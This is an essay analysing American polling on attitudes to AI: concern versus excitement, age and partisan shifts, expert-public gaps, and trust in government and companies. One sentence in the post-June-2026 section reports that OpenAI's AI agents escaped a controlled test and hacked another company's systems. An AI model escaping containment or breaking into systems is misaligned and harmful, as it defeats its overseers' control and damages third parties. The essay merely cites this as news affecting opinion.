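Americans worry about AI much more than they did in 2021, but nearly all of the increase had happened by August 2023, when fewer than one in five had ever used ChatGPT. Pew has asked for predictions about AI's overall impact only since 2024, and those have become somewhat more negative.

People can be worried about AI without expecting it to have a negative impact. In August 2024, Pew found that 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 35% expected its impact on the country to be negative. So at least 16% were mainly concerned about AI but didn't expect a negative impact. Similarly, 17% expected a positive impact, but only 11% were more excited than concerned.

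### The 20-year forecast

The 2024 figures below come from McClain and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from the poll behind the 16%.

| Expected impact over 20 years | August 2024 (on "the United States") | February 2026 (on "society") | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 17% | 16% | −1 |
| Equally positive and negative | 33% | 31% | −2 |
| Negative | 35% | 40% | +5 |
| Not sure | 16% | 13% | −3 |

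The share of Americans expecting AI to have a positive impact was already nearly as low in 2024, and its one-point fall by 2026 is well within the margin of error. The negative share rose five points, more than the roughly two points that chance would account for.

Pew changed the question's wording from "the United States" to "society", which could have affected the answers. A person who thinks AI will help America at the expense of other countries might call its impact positive for the United States but negative for society, but few people seem to think that way. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 5% expected AI to have a positive impact on US competition with China, and 43% expected a negative one.

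Annenberg also offers a more direct check, because it asked about "the U.S." in the same weeks of 2026 that Pew asked about "society". Its negative share was 42%, slightly above Pew's 40%. If the word "society" made people much gloomier, Pew's share should have been higher than Annenberg's. Annenberg asked about 10 years instead of 20 and used a different panel, so the similar results could be partly luck, but the change to "society" probably explains little of the five-point rise.

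Pew also dropped its opening definition of AI in 2026, and the effect of that change is harder to rule out. In 2024, people who had just read about AI recognising speech and pictures may have had milder uses of AI in mind when they made their forecast. That could explain some of the five-point difference.

The rest may come from people making up their minds. By 2026, more Americans had heard a lot about AI, and fewer were unsure about its impact. Many people who were concerned in 2024 did not yet expect a bad outcome, and some of them may have come to expect one since. Checking this would require following the same people from one survey to the next.

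### Concern and excitement

Pew has asked about concern and excitement six times, which makes this its longest series on what Americans think of AI. Pew Research Center published all the results with their dates:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
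| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

More Americans are concerned about AI than in 2021, but it is misleading to say that concern keeps rising. It rose by 14 points in less than eight months and has since stayed within two points of the level it reached.

The 2021 question was slightly different, in that it began with the description of speech and picture recognition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The December 2022 result was nearly the same without that wording, so the change probably made little difference, and measuring the rise from 2022 avoids the issue.

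In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) points out that in June 2026 more than five people were mainly concerned for every one who was mainly excited, compared with about two in 2021. The ratio had already passed five to one by August 2023. It grew so fast partly because the excited share is small, so a fall of eight percentage points nearly halved it.

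### Younger and older adults

The flat national figure conceals large movements in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each age group:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
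| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among people aged 30 and over had essentially stopped rising by 2023. Since then it has grown by only three points among people in their 30s and 40s, and has fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. But among adults under 30, concern also rose in 2023, paused, and then rose another 16 points between August 2024 and June 2026. Adults under 30 and people aged 50 to 64 each make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the adult population, so the rise in one group and the fall in the other nearly cancel out.

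The result for one age group can easily be off by four or five points, so the fall from 52% to 47% among 50-to-64-year-olds in the last year may not be real. The changes since 2023 are too large to be explained by errors of that size.

For most of this period young adults were the least concerned age group, but by 2026 they had caught up. That year 55% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as among people over 65. Young adults had also started out more enthusiastic than older people, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

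The under-30 group also changes as people turn 18 or 30. About 15% of those under 30 in 2026 were too young for the survey in August 2024. Even if these newcomers were 20 points more concerned than the people they replaced, that would add only three points, so most of the 16-point rise must come from young adults changing their minds.

Young adults are also more pessimistic than in 2022 about what AI in health and medicine will do for patients, according to *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026). Medicine is the field in which Americans have the highest hopes for AI.

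### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, the reverse of 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share who were mainly concerned rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans between 2023 and June 2026. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

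President Trump, who favours fast AI development, returned to office in January 2025, between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. All of the ten-point rise in concern among Democrats came after August 2024, which fits the idea that people base their view of AI partly on their view of the president. The timing fits less well for Republicans, whose concern had already fallen four points before the election.

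### What other pollsters found

Most other pollsters that have repeated their own questions found a larger recent change than Pew did. The table gives the share of negative answers in each survey. Gallup conducted its surveys with Bentley University, and the polling firm RMG Research surveyed registered voters for the Napolitan News Service.

| Pollster | Negative answer | Results in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
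| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| Napolitan News Service | AI programs like ChatGPT are bad for America | 34% (June 2023), 28% (July 2025), 40% (December 2025) |
| YouGov | Effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025), 49% (January 2026), 46% (spring 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |

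The trend in Gallup's series depends on the starting year. The negative share is eight points higher than in 2025 but one point lower than in 2023. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* described the latest rise as a turn after two years of improvement. Under-30s are again the exception, with their negative share rising from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) shows the same rise and fall in favourable opinion. Voters were evenly split in June 2023, favourable by 48% to 28% in July 2025, and evenly split again that December, at 41% to 40%.

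YouGov's results are hard to reconcile with that. In late June 2025, 26% of respondents expected AI's effects on society to be positive and 47% expected them to be negative (YouGov, 2025). Less than four weeks later, RMG Research found its most favourable result so far. The samples differ, but the difference in questions probably matters more. RMG asked whether programs like ChatGPT *are* good for America, while YouGov asked what AI's effects *will be*, and many people could like ChatGPT but fear the effects of later AI.

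In YouGov's polls, the negative share rose sharply in the first half of 2025 and has been roughly level since. The positive share rose from 26% in June to 32% in August, fell to 26% in January, and rose to 31% in the spring. The last two changes are about as large as chance might produce in samples of 1,100 people, so they aren't good evidence of a slump or a recovery.

In Quinnipiac University (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points within a year, from 44% to 55%. The positive share fell four points, from 38% to 34%, and the other seven points came from people who had previously given no opinion. This resembles the change in Pew's forecast, where the positive share barely moved while fewer people were unsure. In *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, Birnbaum (2026) calls the Quinnipiac change "an 11% increase", but it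 is an increase of 11 percentage points, or 25%.

Based on these polls, predictions about AI probably became more pessimistic between late 2024 and early 2026. Their results differ for the years before that. Gallup's and RMG's respondents became more positive about AI after 2023, while Pew's stayed about as concerned as before. YouGov's published series starts too late to show how opinion changed in those years.

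### Did growing use make people more negative?

Concern about AI jumped before chatbot use became widespread, which suggests that using chatbots did not cause the rise. When Pew's figure for concern reached 52% in the summer of 2023, only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. That share had more than doubled by February 2026, but concern was still 52% in June 2026.

The clearest example is people aged 65 and over, whose concern rose by 16 points between December 2022 and August 2023. A year later, only 12% of them had ever used a chatbot. Even if all of those users had become concerned because of a bad experience with one, some of the increase would still have come from people who had never used one.

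As a second test, the table compares growth in chatbot use from August 2024 to February 2026 with the change in concern from August 2024 to June 2026.

| Age | Change in chatbot use | Change in concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +11 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +20 points | +4 points |
| 50–64 | +17 points | −9 points |
| 65 and over | +11 points | No change |

AI use grew most among people in their 30s and 40s, whose concern hardly changed. It grew almost as much among 50-to-64-year-olds, who became less concerned. It grew equally among the youngest and the oldest, but concern rose only among the youngest. These group figures can't show what happened to individual users, but they are not what one would expect if use were the main cause of the changes in concern.

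Gallup's series supports the same conclusion for 2023 to 2025, when AI use grew and the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, taken at the end of the steepest rise in negative answers in its series, 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected positive effects on society and 27% expected negative ones. Most of that rise must have come from people who used AI less often or not at all, unless weekly users had been even more positive before.

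Using AI could still affect people's opinions of it by an amount too small to show up in national polls. The claim that Americans are turning against AI *because* they use it more requires a much larger effect.

### News, jobs and data centers

Concern jumped in 2023 amid a burst of news about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, only two weeks before Pew's December survey, so few people had had time to form an opinion of it. Over the next eight months, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. People could follow this news without using a chatbot, and the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in the December survey to 33% in Pew's survey eight months later.

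But hearing about AI can't fully explain the rise in concern either. That share kept rising, to 48% by 2026, while concern stayed level. Perhaps the first wave of news caused most of the rise in concern, and later news mainly confirmed what people already thought.

For the change since 2024, fear for jobs is a better candidate than use. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities went from 56% to 70% in a year. Among employed people, the share concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Pew's figures for the next 20 years rose less overall, from 64% to 71%, but the increase was large in the two groups whose concern grew most:

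| Group | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change in concern, 2024–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +16 points |
| Ages 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +4 points |
| Ages 50–64 | 69% | 72% | −9 points |
| Ages 65 and over | 58% | 63% | No change |
| Democrats | 58% | 75% | +10 points |
| Republicans | 70% | 68% | −6 points |

Pessimism about jobs and concern about AI didn't always rise together. People aged 50 to 64 became slightly more pessimistic about jobs but much less concerned. Dislike of AI could also cause pessimism about jobs, rather than the reverse. A Democrat who comes to dislike AI because of its political supporters may start to believe other bad things about it, including that it will destroy jobs.

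Workers' expectations about AI's effect on jobs in their own industry have fluctuated rather than steadily worsened. In YouGov's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of these jobs fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, even as predictions for society were getting worse. It had risen to 41% by spring 2026.

People had other reasons to be annoyed with AI by early 2026. Birnbaum lists the $650 billion four technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year, the tens of millions of dollars AI investors had put into the midterm elections, and a warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, about "unusually painful" disruption in the job market. Data centers had also drawn local complaints about their electricity use, water use and noise.

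In Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% in spring 2026 to 61% that summer. It rose just as much among the 1,241 people who took part in both, but their expectations of AI's impact on the country hardly changed over those four months.

### After June 2026

No poll published since June has repeated Pew's exact question, so none can show whether the 16% has changed. The closest thing to a trend comes from Reuters and Ipsos, who have asked since March whether AI *is having* a positive or negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said negative in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest so far. In the September poll, 11% said positive and half took neither side.

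That summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. This news could easily have affected opinion, but a three-point change between samples of this size could also be due to chance.

Fear of human extinction from AI is now common enough for pollsters to ask about it regularly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk, which is fair if "risk" includes very small ones. When Ipsos asked in October how large the risk of human extinction from AI was, 33% called it high.

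That October poll, which Ipsos conducted for ABC News and the *Washington Post* among 2,545 adults, also found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 42% is not directly comparable with Pew's 16% because Ipsos offered no middle answer. Younger adults were again more negative, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

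## Why experts are more hopeful than the public

People who work on AI expect far more good from it than other Americans do. In August 2024, when Pew asked the public for its 20-year forecast, it also began putting the question to AI experts. McClain and colleagues published the two sets of answers together:

| Expected impact on the United States over 20 years | AI experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
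| Positive | 56% | 17% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 33% |
| Negative | 15% | 35% |
| Not sure | 6% | 16% |

Among those who expected either a positive or a negative impact, 79% of the experts chose positive, compared with 33% of the public. But 44% of all the experts gave the mixed answer, expected a negative impact or weren't sure.

### Who counted as an expert

Nobody keeps a list of American AI experts, so Pew made one from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a large conference on machine-learning research, to trade events and meetings on ethics and policy. Of the 8,377 people on the list, 1,013 (12%) completed the survey. So few people responded to the first invitations that Pew paused, rewrote the invitations and added a $25 gift card.

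Pew left the experts' answers unweighted because no census figures exist for AI experts, and it warned that the results represent only the people who responded. Of those respondents, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university, and 40% were students. They qualified as experts by working on AI or studying it, which requires no special knowledge of labour markets or elections.

Pew's margin of error for the experts is ±3.1 points, but that doesn't account for how the 88% who never answered might differ from those who did. If only 45% of the nonrespondents were hopeful, the figure for everyone on the list would be 46% instead of 56%. Still, nonresponse is unlikely to explain the whole gap between experts and the public. For the experts' figure to fall to the public's 17%, only about 12% of the nonrespondents could have been hopeful, a smaller share than among the public.

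The experts also differed from the public in sex and ethnicity. Half of them were Asian, and Asian adults are the most hopeful ethnic group in Pew's polls of the public. If the public had the experts' mix of men and women, the share expecting a positive impact would rise from 17% to about 20%. If it had the experts' ethnic mix, the share would rise to about 24%. Adding the two effects gives roughly 27%, still 29 points below the experts.

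Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive impact, a wider gap than among the public. If the experts had included equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of them would have expected a positive impact. Even so, female experts were three times as likely to be hopeful as women in the public. Among experts at private companies, 63% were hopeful, compared with 55% at universities. Age made almost no difference.

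### Where experts and the public agree

Pew Research Center also compared the two groups on particular fields. The table shows the share expecting a positive impact on each over 20 years:

| Field | AI experts | Public | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 points |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 points |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 points |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 points |
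| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 points |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 points |

The two groups disagree most about work and money, and much less about elections and news. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about elections, with 61% expecting a negative impact, compared with 50%. Similar shares of both groups were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and about biased decisions (55% of each).

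Experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs overall (39% versus 64%). But they were more pessimistic about lawyers and truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs for truck drivers, nearly twice the public's share. At least 12% of the experts expected AI both to improve how people do their jobs and to reduce the number of jobs.

### Newer surveys of experts

Pew's expert figures are now two years old, but people still rely on them. Rossi (2026) pointed out in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report on the field, used them for its own comparison with the public.

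Three other studies allow a similar comparison. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of 4,260 people around the world who had published AI papers with an earlier official survey of the British public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 other people, most of them in Europe. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a panel that answers questions about AI every month.

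| Survey | Answer | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% (UK, 2023) |
| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | Long-term impact on society will be negative | 51% | 77% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 42.0% |

Experts were more hopeful than the public in all three surveys, but the size of the gap depends heavily on who took part. Loakman and Lin recruited through mailing lists, social media and Reddit, and half of their experts expected a negative impact, compared with 15% of Pew's. Their sample is too small and informal to overturn Pew's result, but it does show that "AI experts" can mean groups with very different opinions.

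The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the best update, since it asked about the same country and the same 20 years. It found 57.5% of experts hopeful, close to Pew's 56%, so it gives no sign that experts have become less hopeful since 2024. Its public panel was far more hopeful than Pew's, probably in part because it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research. Different answer options could also have raised the public figure.

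The institute also announced that experts had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. This doesn't necessarily indicate growing optimism, because the scale measured the size of a technology's impact, and a technology could score highly by doing enormous harm.

### Does the public know too little?

O'Donovan and colleagues find fault with the idea that people mistrust new technologies because they fear what they don't understand, which they note is how scientists and policymakers have often explained mistrust. This is also the simplest explanation for why experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, and it implies that the public would agree with the experts if it knew more.

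Pew's February 2026 survey offers a rough test, because it asked people how much they had heard or read about AI. Gottfried and colleagues give the forecasts for society and for oneself:

| Answer | Society: heard a lot | Society: heard a little | Oneself: heard a lot | Oneself: heard a little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 20% | 13% | 29% | 17% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 31% | 28% | 27% |
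| Negative | 39% | 41% | 31% | 31% |
| Not sure | 8% | 16% | 12% | 24% |

People who had heard a lot about AI were more hopeful and less often unsure than those who had heard a little, but about as negative. On the personal question, their positive share was 12 points higher, their unsure share was 12 points lower, and their negative share was the same.

Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the public's fear of it. Among people who had heard nothing at all about AI, only 25% expected it to have a negative impact on society, and half weren't sure. This group had just 127 people, so these figures could be off by up to ten points. Among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, 20% expected a positive impact, still 36 points below the share of Pew's experts who did.

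A person can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, for example by reading about layoffs every week but never learning how a chatbot works. The people who had heard a lot were also more likely to be men and to have high incomes, and men and people with high incomes tend to be more hopeful. Studies that test what people know are a better guide to whether people who understand AI are more hopeful about it.

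Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, compared people's scores on tests of up to 25 questions about AI with how willing they were to use it. People who knew less were generally keener, though most people polled beforehand had expected the opposite. They suggest that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A program that can judge whether a joke is funny appears to have a sense of humour, unless one knows that it is matching patterns. For tasks that don't seem to need any human quality, people who knew more were keener.

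Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were less keen to use it, but also less afraid of it, and thought it more capable and more ethical. Those last three attitudes are closer to Pew's question, since Pew didn't ask whether people wanted to use AI. More knowledge may well make people less fearful of AI, even as it makes them less enchanted by it.

Other research is just as mixed, partly because "knowledge" can mean different things. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people with a better understanding of AI ethics found proposed uses of AI slightly less acceptable, while frequent users of generative AI found them more acceptable. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) concludes that familiarity with a particular application tends to improve people's opinion of it. But it also cites evidence that people who know more about computers and AI can see more risk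 because they are more aware of how companies use personal data. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) found no significant link between how much people thought they knew about AI and how willing they were to accept its risks in the legal system. Whether they believed AI was capable mattered more.

About 30% of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey worked in technology outside AI. They presumably knew more about AI than most people, but their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the other public respondents.

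The argument that experts are more hopeful because they know more about AI is strongest on what AI can do. In 2024, 74% of the experts Pew surveyed thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make humans more productive, compared with 17% of the public. Most chatbot users now say chatbots help their productivity, so the experts probably saw something most people hadn't yet experienced.

People can understand what AI can do without knowing how it will affect a country. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and skilled forecasters for their predictions. The experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how quickly such AI would arrive. Since even experts disagree about these effects, a course on machine learning is unlikely to settle the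 question for the public.

### Do experts hope because they profit?

The opposite argument is that the experts are the biased ones, because they have well-paid jobs that depend on AI and don't work in jobs it might eliminate, such as cashier. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public.

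Self-interest seems to affect some opinions. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public material without the copyright holders' consent, and 31% of their experts agreed, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help the experts' careers.

Money does not seem to be the main reason for experts' hopes, however. In Pew's survey, university experts were eight points less hopeful than company employees, a difference barely larger than chance could produce with about 210 company employees in the sample. They were still 38 points more hopeful than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues also found little difference between industry and university researchers on training data, where companies have an obvious financial interest: 43% of those in industry and 47% of those in universities said companies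 should need the creator's explicit permission.

This comparison is an imperfect test of the self-interest argument, because academics benefit from AI too. An AI boom brings them grants, students and attention, and many of the students in Pew's sample presumably hope to work for an AI company. A better test would be to survey well-informed people whose careers don't depend on AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes such a group, known as superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about world politics. In spring 2026, 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, a larger share than among the AI experts. The panel has only about 60 superforecasters, so the figure could be off by 12 points, but even 58% would be well above the public panel's 42%. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025)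 reports a similar result from a survey of strategists and other people who study the future of world affairs. In late 2024, 58% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on global affairs over the next ten years.

These groups don't make their living from AI, but they may be as protected from its harms as the experts are. Income gives some idea of how much this protection matters. In February 2026, upper-income adults were nine points more likely than lower-income adults to expect AI to have a positive impact on society, but they were still much closer to other Americans than to the experts.

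The experts don't think their own trade is safe either. About half or more expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for software engineers. One told Pew's interviewers that the automation of code was exciting, even though it was "in competition with my job".

### Who goes into AI

Experts may be more hopeful because people who already expect AI to do good are more likely to enter the field. If 17% of young people were hopeful, and they were six times as likely as everyone else to go into AI, about 55% of the people in the field would be hopeful. That is almost exactly Pew's figure, and it would hold even if working in AI changed nobody's mind. If the starting figure were 27%, which accounts for the experts' sex and ethnicity, hopeful people would only need to be about three and a half times as likely to enter the field.

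Differences of that size are believable, since few people spend years on something they expect to make the world worse. But 82% of Pew's experts had worked on AI or studied it for at least five years, so they started well before ChatGPT, when most people had no strong opinion about AI's effect on society. They are more likely to have chosen the field out of general enthusiasm for technology. Some pessimists also stay in AI on purpose. Loakman and Lin suggest one possible reason why half of their experts expected harm but still worked on AI, which is that they may hope to steer the technology somewhere better.

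The biggest single reason for the difference is probably that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to choose to work in it, though no survey has followed people from before they entered the field. This is unlikely to be the only reason, because superforecasters didn't choose a career in AI and are at least as hopeful as the people who did.

### Different ideas of AI, and of a good outcome

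Experts and the public may also picture different things when they hear "AI", but the ambiguity of the word alone probably explains little of their disagreement. An expert may think of a system that finds tumours in scans, and a cashier of a self-checkout machine or a chatbot. If this were the main reason they disagree, the gap should shrink when the question names a field, because both would then picture more similar uses. It doesn't shrink for medical care, where it was 40 points, or for how people do their jobs, where it was 50. People can still picture different things within one field, though, such as a better scan or a chatbot in place of a doctor.

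Different ideas of what counts as good may explain more of the gap. Experts and the public agree much more about AI's harms than about its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the British public chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public didn't think AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

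People who see both benefits and harms in AI still have to decide how much each matters. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam said the public fears that AI will erode basic human abilities. Many experts fear this too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public panel expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Most of the experts still expected AI to have a positive impact overall, so at least a quarter of them must have expected both that harm and a positive overall impact, compared with at least 9% of the public panel.

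Experts probably think large gains in health and wealth outweigh such losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that if AI advances rapidly, the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, ten years longer than if it advances slowly. The same panel expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat, however fast AI advances. A person could accept both predictions and answer "very positive" because of the extra ten years, or give the mixed answer because people would be hardly any happier.

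## Confidence in companies and government, and its weight in politics

People can expect AI to harm society without objecting to the technology itself. Suppose two people both answer "somewhat negative" to Pew's question. One thinks machines able to do most human work would be bad for people no matter who built them. The other thinks the same machines could do a lot of good, but expects companies to release them carelessly and Congress to do nothing. Better regulation might change the second person's answer, but probably not the first's.

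Pew asked about this second kind of distrust separately, in August 2024 and again in the survey behind the 16%. Gottfried and colleagues give the full answers on how much confidence people have in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly:

| Confidence | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
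| A great deal | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 5% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Some | 22% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 41% | 39% | 38% |
| None | 21% | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 9% | 7% | 8% | 6% |

In 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government, up from 62% in an earlier poll. The entire increase was in the share with no confidence at all. The figure for companies was 59% in both polls.

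Low confidence in companies or the government isn't enough to make someone a pessimist about AI. Only 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society, so at least 27% had little or no confidence in the government but didn't expect a negative impact. The same minimum for companies is 19%.

The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* described a widening gap between use and trust. For companies, the gap widened only because use rose, as confidence in them stayed the same. The article also suggested that the public had noticed the government's failure to produce a coherent framework for regulating AI. If that were the main explanation, confidence in the government should have fallen among both Republicans and Democrats, but it didn't.

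### Who holds the White House

Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, while many Democrats lost confidence. In their table for both years, Gottfried and colleagues group independents with the party they lean towards.

| Little or no confidence in | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government, Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Government, Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
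| Companies, Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies, Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. Among supporters of the president's party, 54% lacked confidence in the government in 2024 and 61% in 2026. Among supporters of the other party, 70% did in 2024 and 74% in 2026. Supporters of the party out of power were more distrustful both times, by 16 points and then by 13. Distrust was also higher in both groups in 2026, which looks like a smaller, general loss of confidence in addition to the partisan difference.

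The partisan reversal came within two months of Trump's return to office. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center. Few people could have had much of a record to judge by at that point. In most of the 25 countries surveyed for Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), supporters of the governing party were also more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI.

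The answers still mean something, because a Democrat who wants strict rules has a reason to expect fewer of them from a president who favours fast AI development, whatever they otherwise think of him.

The change in confidence in companies is harder to explain than the change in confidence in government, because elections don't decide who runs companies. Democrats and Republicans differed by one point in 2024 and by 12 in 2026. Democrats may have come to see the companies as the president's allies. They may also think that companies behave worse under a lenient regulator, so losing confidence in the government would lower their confidence in companies too. The national figure of 59% does not show this split because the two parties' changes cancelled out.

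Republicans and Democrats differ much less in their forecasts of AI's impact than in their confidence in government to regulate it. In February 2026, 19% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats expected a positive impact on society, and the parties were six points apart on a negative one. Both gaps are larger than chance would explain, but less than half the 13-point gap in confidence in government. That confidence depends heavily on who holds office, while the overall share expecting a positive impact, 16%, would probably have been about the same under a different president.

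### A quarter, a third or nearly half

The share of Americans who say they trust their government on AI depends on how pollsters ask. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 25% had at least some confidence in the government on AI, compared with 29% in August 2024. But in the March 2025 survey, which drew on the same panel, 44% had at least some trust and 47% had little or none.

The 15-point rise in trust over seven months and the 19-point fall that followed were probably due mostly to differences in the questions. In March, Pew asked about trust in the United States, in a series that also covered the European Union and China. In the other two surveys, it asked about confidence in "the U.S. government." The United States may have looked fairly good next to China, which few people in most countries trust on AI. "Some" was also the second most positive of four answers in March, but the middle one of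 five in February.

Ipsos (2025) got a third result that same spring when it asked online samples in 30 countries whether they agreed or disagreed that they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly". Among Americans, 31% agreed and 58% disagreed. Pew's 67% is a solid measure of change because Pew repeated its question word for word, but given the other results, it is not a definitive figure for the share of Americans who distrust the government on AI.

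### Distrust of AI, or of everyone

Americans don't seem to single out AI for distrust. In the Ipsos survey, 37% trusted AI not to discriminate against any group of people, while 33% trusted people not to. The same share, 33%, trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The questions cover different things, so the small differences between the results don't mean much. Still, the AI question got the highest share, and a public that mainly feared the technology would have given it the lowest.

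Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) compared trust in different users of the same technology. It scored each by net trust, the share who trust them to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't:

| Who is using AI | Net trust |
| --- | --- |
| Respondents themselves | +16 |
| Family members | +7 |
| Friends | +5 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Large tech companies | −18 |
| News organisations | −22 |
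| Social media | −23 |
| Hollywood | −27 |

The federal government also scored below AI companies. Distrust of the technology can't explain the 30-point drop from "myself" to "AI companies", since both would be using AI. People may rate themselves too generously. Some do distrust AI itself, as 48% of people aged 65 and over told Morning Consult that they didn't trust it at all, about twice the share among Millennials.

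### Does low trust lower expectations?

People who don't trust the government to regulate AI might naturally expect worse things from the technology. The 2024 election offers a rough test, because it changed how much each party's supporters trusted the government, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. If trust affects concern about AI, each group's concern should have risen where its trust fell and fallen where its trust rose.

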